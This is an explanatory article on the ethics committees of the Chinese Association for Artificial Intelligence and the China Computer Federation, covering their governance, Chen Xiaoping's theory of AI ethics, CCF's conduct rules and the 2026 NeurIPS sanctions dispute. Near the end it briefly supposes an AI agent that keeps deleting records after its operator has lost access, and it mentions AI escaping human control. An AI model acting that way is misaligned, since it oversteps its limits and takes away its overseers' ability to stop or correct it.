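# The AI Ethics Committees of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the China Computer Federation

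## The two societies, their ethics committees and who leads them

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI, 中国人工智能学会) and the China Computer Federation (CCF, 中国计算机学会) are national learned societies in China (membership organisations for people in a scientific field). CAAI covers artificial intelligence, and CCF covers computing as a whole. Each has set up a committee on ethics. In 2018 CAAI chose Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist, to form a committee that would draft AI ethics guidelines for the country. CCF announced its committee in June 2020, with a computer scientist and a philosopher as joint chairs, and gave it the broader subject of professional and academic conduct across computing.

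Both committees followed a national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. The plan included ethical norms among the measures needed to support the technology's development. Chinese research on AI ethics grew quickly afterwards, as Hou Naizhen (侯, 2022) recounts in a Japanese-language survey, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*.

Neither committee is a state agency, but the societies they belong to are not as independent of the state as a professional body in London or New York usually is. This affects how much weight to give the word "independent" when CCF uses it.

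### What a national learned society is

CCF dates from 1962 and has about 100,000 paying members. Its charter (*中国计算机学会章程*), which the congress of members' delegates adopted on 29 October 2023, defines it as a voluntary, non-profit academic organisation with legal registration. Under article 5, CCF accepts guidance and supervision from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, 中国科学技术协会), which oversees its professional work, and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which keeps the register of such organisations. Under article 4, it upholds the overall leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and maintains a Party organisation inside the society.

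CAST and the ministry can block some decisions. Charter amendments passed by the delegates take effect only after CAST has agreed to them and the ministry has approved them. Both must also clear any early or late change of board, and any president, vice-president or secretary-general above the age limit. Holders of all three offices must follow the Party's line and policies.

CAST's charter, the *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), defines it as a people's organisation under Party leadership, and as a bridge between the Party and government on one side and scientists and engineers on the other. Advising the state is part of a national society's purpose under CAST's general rules, the *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), which give the societies four duties: to serve people working in science and technology, innovation-led development, public scientific literacy, and the decision-making of the Party and government.

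For English readers, CCF describes itself rather differently. There it is an organisation "run independently with no funding from government", whose members choose the board, the executive board and the supervisory council in open elections. (CCF's phrase is "open and margin election", which is presumably a translation of 差额选举, an election with more candidates than seats.)

The charter mostly supports the claim about elections. The delegates' congress elects the president, vice-presidents, board and supervisors, and the board elects the executive board from among its members. However, CCF also agrees to accept oversight by appointed supervisors (委派监事), and the charter does not specify who appoints them. Article 45 lists government funding among the society's possible sources of income, though CCF may well take none. The claim of independence is harder to support. CCF seems to pick its own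 officers, set its own budget and decide which committees to have, but it could not change its charter without CAST's consent, or drop the clause on Party leadership and remain a CAST society.

Under the charter, CCF's branches, including its ethics committee, have no legal personality and may not write their own charters. Their money goes through CCF's accounts, they may do only what CCF authorises, and CCF is legally liable for them. The board, or the executive board between board meetings, creates and closes them and appoints their heads, who may not be older than 70. If the ethics committee writes a code, it remains a draft unless the board adopts it.

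Sun Ninghui has led CCF since January 2024, when he took over from Mei Hong (CCF, 2024). The president serves a single four-year term.

CAAI is also a national society, so CAST's general rules should apply to it in the same way. *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, called CAAI China's only "state-level" AI association and said that 22 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering belonged to it. "State-level" probably translates 国家级, which distinguishes CAAI from provincial and city societies but does not make it a government body. *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policy initiatives, gives CAAI's purpose simply as supporting AI research in China.

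Like CCF, CAAI works partly through specialist branches, some of which are based at universities. The office of its society for extenics, a Chinese-founded discipline, is a research institute at Guangdong University of Technology. Li Deyi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, headed CAAI in 2019. Dai Qionghai was its chairman by October 2021, when he addressed a congress described in Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021). There is no reason to assume that CCF's election rules or its statement about government money apply to CAAI.

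Societies like these can also issue group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary technical standards issued by a society or association rather than the state. The Chongqing Artificial Intelligence Society (重庆市人工智能学会), a local body that bases its rules on the national provisions for group standards, defines its own as standards it develops with market participants to meet market and innovation needs. Its standards may not conflict with national or industry standards. Companies adopt a group standard by choice or because a customer asks for it. CCF has a separate committee that develops CCF standards and promotes testing and certification against them, so an AI ethics standard from either society does not necessarily come from its ethics committee.

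### The CAAI committee

Chen Xiaoping is a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, where he directs the robotics laboratory. He was best known for KeJia, a service robot that won international competitions, and Jia Jia, a humanoid that the press nicknamed the "Robot Goddess". CAAI asked him to set up a committee and draw up guidelines, which would go to policymakers after a round of studies in particular industries.

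The committee's founding date depends on which event is counted. In January 2019 Xinhua reported that CAAI "has set up" the committee, but the next paragraph said only that CAAI had appointed Chen to set it up. That month the *South China Morning Post* article *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines* reported that the committee had held its first conference in 2018 and would meet again in May. Another Xinhua report, *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), dated Chen's appointment to 2018. Hou, however, dates the founding to 26 May 2019, citing a web page from the Berggruen Institute's China centre about a forum on AI ethics.

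These dates can all be right. Chen got the job in 2018 and held a first meeting that year, and the committee had some sort of formal launch in May 2019. That month, Li Deyi spoke of his "great expectations" for the committee at a CAAI-linked technology conference in Nanjing.

The committee may not have been formally established even after its launch. Hou's bibliography includes a December 2019 article whose byline gives Chen's title as director of CAAI's 人工智能伦理专委会（筹）. The bracketed 筹 means "in preparation", and Chinese organisations add it to the name of a body that is already working but not yet formally established. Chen was therefore still using a provisional title seven months after the supposed founding date. It is safest to say that CAAI commissioned the committee in 2018, that it was active from then on, and that its formal status was still pending at the end of 2019, rather than to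 give either year as its founding date.

The sources differ on the name as well as the dates. 专委会 is short for 专业委员会, a specialist or professional committee, which Xinhua translates literally in "Professional Committee for AI Ethics". The *South China Morning Post* calls it only the "ethics committee". Hou uses two Japanese names, meaning "AI ethics committee" and "AI ethics and morality committee", for what is plainly one body. None of these sources calls it a working committee (工作委员会, or 工委会 for short), a term Chinese societies use for a different class of branch, and it is not clear whether CAAI later moved it into that class.

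Even less is known about the committee's members, and Chen is the only one these accounts name. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the committee's discussions included people from AI research and industry, sociology and law, but did not give their names or employers. Chen told Xinhua that research leaders at Microsoft, the China Robot Industry Alliance, Peking University's Berggruen centre and the news app Jinri Toutiao had expressed support for his plan to write guidelines. This does not mean they were members, since they could support the plan without helping to write the guidelines.

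Hou's article, published in June 2022, names Chen as the committee's director, but it covers developments only up to January 2021, and Hou last consulted the web sources in March 2021. It is therefore too old to show who holds the post in 2026. These accounts describe Chen as an academic commissioned by a learned society and don't mention a seat on any state advisory body.

### The CCF committee

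The founding of CCF's committee is more clearly documented, though the announcement carries an odd date. In it, CCF (2020) argued that a society of computing professionals ought to have norms of conduct and require its members and others in the field to follow them. CCF already had rules on academic conduct, the *中国计算机学会学术道德规范* (2017), which deal with matters such as plagiarism and fabricated data. The new Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics had a wider brief. It was to study codes of conduct in computing and related fields, then propose norms for individual practitioners and for organisations, meaning research institutions and companies that supply products. CCF would publish the norms once its board had approved them.

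Unlike CAAI's brief to Chen Xiaoping, which singles out AI, CCF's brief applies equally to an engineer who builds payroll software and one who trains language models.

The announcement is dated 16 June 2020, and its title, "CCF Will Establish the Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics", is in the future tense. But further down, CCF reports that its executive board approved the co-chairs on 27 June. The later date is more reliable for the appointments. A separate notice of 1 July from CCF (2020) covers other business from an executive board meeting on 27 June, including a secret ballot for the heads of two other committees. CCF most likely posted its plan in mid-June and added the names after the meeting without changing the date at the top.

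CCF wanted two chairs from the start, one from science and technology and one from philosophy and ethics, and planned to draw the committee's members from both groups. The technical chair was Chen Daoxu, a professor of computer science at Nanjing University who had run both its computer science department and its software college. He was also a CCF fellow and honorary board member, a former head of its education committee, and its representative in accrediting Chinese engineering degrees. CCF praised him mostly for his record in teaching and professional standards, which suits a committee that writes codes of conduct, but cited no research on ethics.

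The other chair, Wang Guoyu, is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. She has a master's degree from the Free University of Berlin and a doctorate from a joint programme between Dalian University of Technology and the University of Stuttgart. Much of her work is on medical and biological ethics, and she led a national research project on the ethics of precision medicine. She has also written about the digital world with Mei Hong, then CCF's president.

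Of the three known chairs, only Wang has visible ties to the state. When CCF appointed her, she was already on the advisory committee for Shanghai's national AI experimental zone. According to *Guoyu Wang* (2026), Fudan University's June biography of her, she now sits on the medical subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee and on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance. She is also vice-chair of a CAST committee on science and technology ethics that deals with United Nations consultative affairs.

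Besides her CAST committee seat, she directs an institute on the ethics of technology that CAST and Fudan founded together in November 2022, according to Fudan University's *科技伦理与人类未来研究院博士后工作站* (2026). CAST supervises CCF. The overlap is neither scandalous nor surprising in such a small field, but it means that the philosopher CCF brought in from outside computing was already part of the system that oversees CCF, or later became part of it.

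The announcement has no deputy chairs and no ordinary members, so the planned mix of technologists and ethicists is visible only at the top.

### Does the CCF committee still exist?

CCF's English list, *17 Working Committees and their functions*, gives some reason for doubt. It contains only sixteen committees, and the ethics committee is not one of them. It lists complaints about members' academic ethics under the Committee on Academic Affairs.

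That evidence is weaker than it looks. The missing seventeenth entry could be the ethics committee, dropped by mistake, or something else. The heading could also be out of date, since CCF's English self-description gives the number of working committees as sixteen. CCF may never have classed the ethics committee as a working committee, since the 2020 announcement does not use the term. Hearing complaints was not in the committee's original mandate, so its assignment elsewhere does not reduce the committee's role. Under the current charter, closing a branch requires a decision of the board or executive board, so an omission from a web page would not close the committee.

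*Dean*, an undated profile of Wang by her own university, Fudan, is better evidence. It lists her as co-chair of the CCF committee and as dean of the institute that opened in November 2022, so Fudan must have written or revised it after that date. The committee, or at least her title, therefore still existed more than two years after the committee was founded. The June 2026 biography lists no CCF post, although it includes her role as vice-chair of an ethics committee at the Chinese Society for Cell Biology. She has probably stepped down, or the post has lapsed.

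Chen Daoxu may also have left as chair. He had been researching and teaching for nearly forty years by 2020, so he could easily have since reached the age limit of 70 for heads of branches, if it applies to this committee. The committee could have continued without him. It probably still existed at some point after November 2022, but its status in 2026 is unknown.

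## The CAAI committee's guidelines project and Chen Xiaoping's theory of AI ethics

Chen Xiaoping described the plan for CAAI's guidelines to Xinhua in January 2019. The committee would first study data services, medical AI, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots for elderly care. It would publish that research and then submit draft guidelines to policymakers. Chen set no deadline but said the work would take quite a while.

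Under this plan, the committee would start with particular industries and work up to general rules, and the government would decide what to do with the result. Chen wanted guidelines because many AI applications could be autonomous. A humanoid robot might one day become part of people's daily lives, and no one could be sure what risks it would bring.

By June, Chen was proposing a larger plan for a whole system of AI ethics, including mechanisms to put the guidelines into effect, and told Xinhua that the guidelines should work on three levels. The top level is the basic mission of AI, which would stay the same for a long time. The middle level consists of ethical rules that follow from this mission. The bottom level consists of compulsory codes of practice for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation.

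The bottom level is the most likely to change what companies do, but CAAI can't supply it alone because its group standards are voluntary. The codes could become compulsory only if a regulator took up the committee's draft, and Chen seems to have assumed in his design that one would.

### What came out

No draft or final guidelines from the committee have turned up, nor have the five sector studies or any CAAI group standard or public initiative on AI ethics. They may exist, since officials can hold a draft for years without publishing it, and group standards are easy to miss. But Hou surveyed Chinese work up to January 2021 and could not confirm any concrete results either, despite expecting the committee to become an important research centre. In September 2021 a national expert committee issued its own Ethical Norms for AI, which probably made guidelines from a learned society less useful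 to policymakers.

The committee held forums with the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University, starting in May 2019. The third took place in Hangzhou on 6 June, during the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes the talks in detail but omits the year, which was almost certainly 2021. An annual series that began in 2019 would have reached its third meeting that year, and one speaker discussed an article about Facebook published in March 2021.

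The AI ethics website of Chen's university recommends a textbook, *人工智能伦理导引* (roughly, *An Introduction to AI Ethics*), but does not present it as the committee's work. The textbook probably dates from 2021, because Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeatedly cites the first sixty pages of a book from that year, most likely this one.

Chen's papers are the best available guide to what the guidelines might have contained, but he published them under his own name, and there is no sign that CAAI adopted them.

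### Three risks and a mission

Chen thought AI ethics had become urgent because the industry was developing much faster than it could set rules for itself. In a December 2019 article, which Hou summarises, he divided the resulting worries into three classes.

He called the first "loss of technical control", meaning that AI escapes human control and ends up ruling humanity. Chen thought this impossible in the short term. He wrote that AI experts had not predicted it and that nobody had firm evidence it would happen. He thought people should take the risk seriously in the long term, but through scientific research rather than guesswork.

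"Misuse of technology" covers harm to users from immature products or missing ethical controls, such as breaches of privacy, unsafe systems and unfair decisions. Chen said this was already happening, because scientists, companies and regulators did not understand the ethical problems well enough and had no norms for them. Yet he did not want to slow the industry down, because he thought this would delay the solution. He argued that new industries always have such problems at first, and that only further technical and industrial development removes them.

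The last class is "loss of control over application", where AI works as intended but its widespread use damages society. Chen's example is many people losing their jobs and being unable to find others quickly. But he also argued that automation was unavoidable because companies were already short of people for simple, mechanical work, which he considered contrary to human nature.

These replies are weaker than the classification. If missing norms cause the misuse, writing norms should help whether or not the industry grows faster. Cars, for example, became safer partly because governments required it. And a shortage of workers for dull jobs does not much help someone who has just lost a different job.

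Chen wrote that the "basic mission" of AI ethics is to give AI ethical support and promote its harmonious coexistence with human welfare. That means encouraging AI to do good as well as preventing harm. On this view, a country that has the technology to help its old people but never builds the product has failed ethically, even though no one has broken a rule. Guidelines that consist only of prohibitions don't cover this kind of failure.

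Chen described a loop for carrying out the mission, in which researchers work under ethical principles and detailed rules, companies turn the results into products, and the products create new social demands that prompt more research. He wanted separate departments for technical research and for ethics, with the ethics departments writing and improving the rules.

Chen returned to the subject in September 2020 with a paper in *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究) on six topics concerning the goals, tasks and paths of AI ethics. The parts that Hou discusses no longer mention the separate departments and focus more on changing how companies innovate. Scientists and philosophers assume that people care whether a robot's displays of emotion are real, but Chen thinks that people usually don't. In the paper, he asks whether society should accept this attitude or try to correct it. The question probably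 came partly from his own laboratory, where people who took part in experiments with the humanoid Jia Jia felt that it was neither a person nor a thing.

### When current methods work

The more technical half of the theory is about reliability. Chen argues that existing AI methods need "closedness" (封闭性), meaning that people should apply them only in closed scenarios.

One example, discussed in Chen's paper, is AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go without studying human games. At each turn it chose among at most 362 options, one for every point on the board plus a pass. The rules never changed, and the final position determined the winner. The program could therefore play 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, and learn from every result. This kind of training would fail if the rules changed unpredictably or if no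 one could tell a win from a loss.

Chen concludes that the remarkable abilities of such systems come partly from autonomous learning and in large part from people choosing or building a problem with clear boundaries. A company that wants a reliable product should therefore either find a closed scenario or change the surroundings until they are closed enough, for example by keeping pedestrians out of the area where a vehicle drives itself.

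Chen uses a related idea to explain why ethical problems such as loss of privacy arise. He gives three causes: codes of practice lag behind the technology, people are bad at predicting long-term effects, and traditional design has an "ethical non-closedness". The last phrase presumably means that a design brief specifies what a product must do but leaves ethical requirements open, so engineers can meet the brief and still build something harmful.

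Here he cites the Dutch ethicist Noëmi Manders-Huits, who has written on how designers can build moral values into a technology from the start. She wrote a chapter on this approach with Jeroen van den Hoven, who called in 2019 for more cooperation with China on AI ethics. The chapter is on the university's reading list. The committee's early foreign contacts may therefore have influenced Chen's theory, even though they did not lead to any guidelines.

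### Gongyi innovation

Chen thinks the deeper cause of many of these risks is the way companies innovate. He calls the present system Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and describes it as a commercial combination of market factors. It is efficient in that companies make profits, users get what they want and the state collects tax. But Chen says it has no other ethical constraints and works badly where people need something that isn't profitable enough, such as elderly care or long-term employment. According to the Berggruen Institute, he said at the 2021 forum that this system causes more ethical problems, and worse ones, than technology itself does.

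Chen's alternative is gongyi innovation (公义创新), where 公义 means roughly "public justice". It would combine market and non-market factors in a just way. In the 2020 paper, this meant giving weight to social as well as economic benefits and accommodating different cultural traditions. Chen accepts that ethical constraints on the existing system can solve what he calls simple problems, such as data security and the fairness of algorithms. He doesn't think they can resolve a conflict between commerce and ethics, because a company still has no reason to build what society needs but customers can't pay for.

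That leaves the question of who would pay. Chen's 2021 paper proposes ways to build a "dynamic mechanism" (the forces that would keep gongyi innovation going) and applies the idea to elderly care. He cites a dissertation by Siobhan O'Mahony on community-managed software projects, so open-source software may be one of his models. Volunteers and companies have built valuable programs together, often without charging users. The precedent is limited, though, because a program can be copied for almost nothing and a care home has to be staffed every night. Taxes and social insurance already pay for some needs that the market neglects, and gongyi innovation would have to do something that they don't.

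Chen's proposal also depends on separating research from application. He finds both meanings in dictionary definitions of "technology", then argues that AI research and its direct results are usually value-neutral, while product development and products are not. He concludes that regulators should treat the two differently. Studying deep learning algorithms would count as research, and a neural network that a company has trained for its customers as application. Not everyone around Chen seems to agree, as his university's reading list includes a paper by Piao Yi, Ye Bin and Xu Fei that analyzes algorithms and refers in its title to AI's "value non-neutrality".

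### A care robot as an example

Elderly care was one of the five sectors in the 2019 plan and is the main example in Chen's 2021 paper, so it is a reasonable case for testing the theory. Suppose a company makes a robot that brings a frail man his medicine, lifts him out of bed and keeps him company.

Bringing the medicine is close to a closed task because a pharmacist can label a limited number of drugs, the times are fixed, and a scanner can check each dose. Lifting the man is harder. The company can standardise the bed and harness, but he may faint or grab the rail, and a mistake could break his hip. Conversation is open because he can say anything, and no score reliably measures whether an answer was good for him. Chen's condition would support letting the robot deliver medicine alone, but would require a carer nearby when it lifts the man. Under the same condition, the company would have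 no grounds to promise that the robot's conversation is always safe.

Of Chen's three risk classes, the danger of AI ruling humanity does not apply to a robot like this. Its camera in the bedroom and an error in lifting someone both belong under misuse of technology. If care homes buy thousands of the robots and dismiss their staff, that is loss of control over application. A man who grows attached to the robot while his family stop visiting is harder to classify, because no one has misused anything and the harm may be too private to count as a social effect. Chen's question about emotional robots fits this case better than any of his three classes.

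Gongyi innovation also concerns access. The people who most need the robot may be the least able to buy it, so Chen would want some non-market contribution, such as public money or volunteers' time. The theory doesn't provide a rule for hard choices, such as how much privacy the man should give up for a lower risk of falling, and guidelines for the sector would have needed one.

### Objections from the 2021 forum

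Chen was one of nine speakers in Hangzhou, and several of the other talks bear on his theory. He had called algorithmic fairness a simple problem, but Yao Xin, a computer scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, made it sound difficult. Yao said that 82 of 101 AI guidance documents that governments, universities and companies issued between 2010 and 2020 listed justice and fairness. But researchers measure fairness in at least five ways, which can contradict one another, and a fairer model may be less accurate. Yao proposed training models for several objectives at once and looking for a balance. That helps, but someone still has to make the ethical decision of which balance is right.

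Two speakers considered whether companies could regulate themselves. Cao Jianfeng of the Tencent Research Institute thought they were making progress through internal review committees, technical tools, cloud-based ethics services, certification and staff training. Liu Xiao of McGill University was more doubtful. She cited Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after a dispute over a paper, and the article on Facebook, which argued that curbing false content would hurt the company's business because it depends on keeping users engaged. Employees who work on AI ethics have to promote it while subject to the company's incentives. Liu's examples support Chen's claim that extra constraints don't remove a conflict between commerce and ethics.

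Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, looked to legislation. In Xu's account, algorithms control people by profiling them, then recommending things to them, and finally making decisions about them. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed two months after the forum, addresses each step. Profiling requires consent and must be no more detailed than necessary, people can opt out of personalised recommendations, and they can ask for an explanation of an automated decision or for a human to intervene. With this law, the state made compulsory rules of the kind Chen wanted at the bottom of his system.

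The second panel was more philosophical. Peter Hershock of the East-West Center in Hawaii distinguished tools, which a person can decline to use, from technologies, which change society for everyone. Most AI ethics guidelines deal with faulty design and misuse, which Hershock considers risks of tools. He worried more about systems that capture attention so effectively that people lose the ability to think ahead and learn from their mistakes. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was similarly concerned about institutions that use old data to decide people's opportunities, and called for a new social contract. Tobias Rees of the Berggruen Institute argued that machine learning upsets the concept of the human on which ethical rules rely, so the rules may not address the problems they are meant to. Zhu Jing of Xiamen University saw AI as an extension of human nature and asked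 whether it could help people overcome their prejudices.

Hershock's point is the most damaging to Chen's reliability condition. Closedness helps a system do well on the measure its designers chose, but that measure may be the wrong one. A video app, for example, can operate in a well-defined setting with a clear measure of success and still wear down its users' attention.

### General-purpose models and agents

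Chen developed these ideas just as developers were changing how they built AI models. *通用模型的伦理与治理* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022) describes how developers used to build a separate model for each task, with a lot of manual work and a specialised dataset. They then began to train one very large model in advance and adapt it to many tasks with a little extra data. Closedness suits the older method, because developers usually know where people will use a single-purpose model but don't know where people will use a general-purpose one.

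Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, add to the difficulty. In a July interview with the People's Daily (2026), the academic Zhu Konglin said that models and agents now write plans, make initial medical assessments, take part in company decisions and operate devices by themselves, sometimes in ways that people cannot fully predict. Few of these settings are closed, so Chen's condition no longer describes where AI can do useful work.

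It is still useful for deciding how far to trust AI without checking its work. An agent that repairs software and must pass thorough tests works in a fairly closed setting, unlike the same agent negotiating with a stranger. People can also partly close a setting by restricting what an agent may access or requiring approval before irreversible actions. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, takes a similar approach to law. It traces many AI risks to a mismatch between 能 (roughly, the power to do things) and 智 (intelligence), and argues that regulation should fit both to the task instead of working through a list of dangers.

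General-purpose models are harder to reconcile with the other parts of Chen's theory. A large pre-trained model can be a research result and a commercial product at the same time, so a regulator who treats research as neutral and products as value-laden would not know which rules to apply.

Chen's risk classes have a similar problem. He associated loss of technical control with machines ruling humanity and placed it in the distant future. In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, an article in CCF's magazine, the computer scientist Li Guojie (2026) warns about "unconscious intelligence" that human civilisation does not constrain and that can keep changing the real world without a kill switch. This danger doesn't require machines to rule humanity. An agent that goes on deleting records after its operator has lost access would be a small example. Chen would call this misuse,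 because an immature product is harming its users, but the agent is also out of control. His reasons for placing loss of control in the distant future do not apply to this case.

Chen still writes about AI ethics. *2025年论文发表* (2025), the publication list of his USTC Robotics Lab, includes a four-page article, "Three Principles of AI" (人工智能三原则), in the journal *探索与争鸣*. Its subtitle is about the harmonious coexistence of machine intelligence and human welfare, which is very close to the mission he set out in 2019. No statement by the committee since 2023 has been found, on agents or any other subject.

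## CCF's conduct rules, penalties and public statements

CCF's executive board passed its academic conduct rules on 3 June 2006 for a two-year trial. The rules carry penalties, unlike anything the CAAI committee is known to have written.

The rules bind CCF's members, its offices and the organisations it has contracts with. They also bind anyone who takes part in CCF's academic activities or publishes work there, so a student who isn't a member comes under them by submitting a paper to a CCF conference.

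Authors may not plagiarise text or ideas, including unpublished ones, and borrowed material may not make up the main part of their work. They may not deliberately invent or alter results, data or citations to reach a conclusion they want. Members must describe their careers truthfully on official forms. Nobody involved in CCF's reviews and awards may accept gifts of money. Authors may not submit the same paper to two places, and once a conference accepts a paper, someone must attend to present it.

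Under article 8, if a CCF member publishes invented experimental results, CCF posts the member's name and offence on its website and in its periodicals, cancels the membership and bars the person from rejoining for two years. For four years, CCF also refuses the person's papers at its own conferences and journals and at the conferences of its specialist committees. The rules don't affect the person's university job or prevent foreign journals from accepting their later papers.

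The penalties are uneven. An author who sends one paper to two conferences gets the same four-year ban as someone who fabricates data but, unlike the fabricator, keeps their CCF membership. A reviewer who takes money for a favourable report can get anything from a warning to the loss of CCF awards and honours, which has little effect on a reviewer who has none. The rules contain no procedure for investigating a complaint, hearing the accused or appealing. Complaints go to CCF's Academic Affairs committee, and the executive board has final authority to interpret the rules.

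These rules all concern honesty in research, not the harm an AI system may do. An engineer could comply with every article while publishing accurate results about a face-recognition system that the police then misuse.

The rules also predate AI-written papers and fit them poorly. If a chatbot copies another researcher's paragraph into a draft, the ban on plagiarism seems to cover the author who submits it. An author who submits a reference the chatbot made up is harder to punish, because the ban on false citations applies only to deliberate fabrication, and the author may not have checked the reference. The rules don't require authors to disclose that they used AI, though CCF's journals and conferences may have separate rules on this.

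It is unclear whether the 2006 rules ever formally took full effect. Their trial period was due to end in June 2008, and they needed approval from the congress of members' delegates to take full effect. The copy on CCF's website records only the executive board's vote. The delegates may have approved the rules later without anyone updating that copy, or CCF may have kept using the trial version.

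### The missing code and the standards procedure

CCF wanted its ethics committee to produce codes that went further, covering companies as well as individuals. CCF said the codes would express its values and agree with the "universal value orientation of human beings".

No such code has turned up, so no text shows what CCF would ask of an AI developer. This is weak evidence that no such code exists, since CCF could have issued one under another title.

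A code for companies would also need different penalties. A four-year ban on papers means little to a software business that doesn't publish any. CCF could publicly name a company, or expel one that is a member, but it cannot fine companies or take their products off the market. CCF's Committee on Technology for Good uses praise instead, choosing "excellent cases" of socially useful technology each year.

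CCF can also issue norms through its voluntary group standards. *中国计算机学会标准管理办法* (2022), which took effect on 23 August that year, sets out the procedure. CCF's members and committees can propose standards, so the ethics committee could have used this route.

If CCF members wanted a standard on testing recruitment software for discrimination, for example, five individual members or three member companies could ask to form a study group, which would normally have a year to make the case for it. Up to three organisations would then lead the drafting, each either a CCF company member or a university or research institute with at least twenty professional members of CCF. People and organisations in the relevant working group would get about a month to comment in writing, and CCF would treat silence as agreement. A review panel would then examine the draft, with at least half its participants from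 the standards committee's own pool of experts. After three failures the project would end, and nobody could propose it again for three years.

The standards committee gives final approval to a standard, either at a full meeting or through its executive committee. Unlike an ethics code, a standard doesn't need a vote by CCF's board, so it should be easier to issue.

The drawback is that the lead organisations normally pay for the work, alone or with other participants. A company that makes recruitment software could help fund and write the test for its own product. It would know the technical problems well, but would also have a reason to choose a test its product already passes. The procedure encourages standards stricter than the national ones but doesn't require them.

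A standard like this could still matter, because a cautious employer could refuse to buy software that lacks CCF's certificate. CCF also encourages the state to adopt its standards as national or industry standards when they are ready. It is unclear whether CCF has ever used the procedure for AI ethics.

### The recommended list

CCF has more influence over researchers through its list of recommended international conferences and journals, which it sorts into classes A, B and C. The Academic Affairs committee, which hears misconduct complaints, also reviews and publishes this list.

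The ranking is meant to be a collective academic judgment. For the 2013 edition, the committee had to consider 261 journals and 313 conferences. A final panel voted on class A conferences, while CCF's president and secretary-general watched without voting. In the preface, the committee called the list a recommendation that represented only CCF's view. According to CCF, the next revision took a year and ended with a secret ballot on 21 December 2015, after specialists in each field had examined data on the class A candidates.

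Universities and employers have given the list more weight than its preface claims for it. Chinese universities use its classes in promotions and performance reviews, as the technology site Leiphone explains in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Jin Yezi (金, 2026), in *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文*, reported that Tencent, SenseTime and other companies had agreed that a student who was first author of a paper accepted by a new Chinese conference would get the same credit in recruitment as for a CCF class A paper.

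A conference that CCF removes from its list can therefore lose Chinese authors even if its quality hasn't changed. In March 2026, CCF threatened to use this power.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A non-profit foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading machine-learning conferences. By 2025 the conference depended heavily on Chinese research. China overtook the United States that year in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

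On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS foundation published a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a broad government database of restricted organisations. Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii were among the Chinese companies affected. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters (2026) reported that NeurIPS had previously excluded only organisations on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers.

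CCF responded on 25 March with a statement that the newspaper Guangming Daily reproduced. CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange, whose core values it described as openness, inclusiveness, equality and cooperation. It urged all computer scientists in China to stop submitting papers to the conference and to refuse to review or do other academic work for it. CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from the recommended list if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake.

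The statement came from CCF as a whole and does not mention the ethics committee. CCF also did not indicate that the specialists who normally assess conferences would vote on removing NeurIPS. The threat was unrelated to the quality of the papers, so carrying it out would have used an academic ranking as a sanction.

CCF's complaint was reasonable on its own terms, since a student at a blacklisted institution may have done nothing wrong and reviewers are supposed to judge a paper regardless of its author's employer. But some of the exclusions also raised an AI ethics question. In 2019 the US Commerce Department had put SenseTime, Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision on a trade blacklist, accusing them of involvement in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The companies rejected the accusations. CCF defended the right of all institutions to publish but did not discuss what any of them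 had built.

*NeurIPS reverses policy excluding US-sanctioned entities after boycott calls* reports that other Chinese societies, including those for automation and for image and graphics, joined the call for a boycott. Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers and called the policy "absurd", according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois also declined to review, for the first time since 2020.

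CAST, which supervises CCF, followed on 27 March. It condemned the conference for bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, a phrase quoted in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. Researchers applying for CAST projects could no longer submit papers from that year's NeurIPS as their representative work. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant national society had assessed it fairly. For an AI paper, that would presumably be a society such as CCF or CAAI.

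NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day. NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the law required it to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The restriction would again apply only to those on the Specially Designated Nationals list. NeurIPS compared its corrected policy to those of ACM and IEEE, two large international computing and engineering societies.

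The explanation is plausible. According to Caixin Global, the US Treasury's sanctions office clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, though substantially rewriting a sanctioned party's work might not be. So a conference that mainly reviews papers had little reason to adopt the wider ban deliberately.

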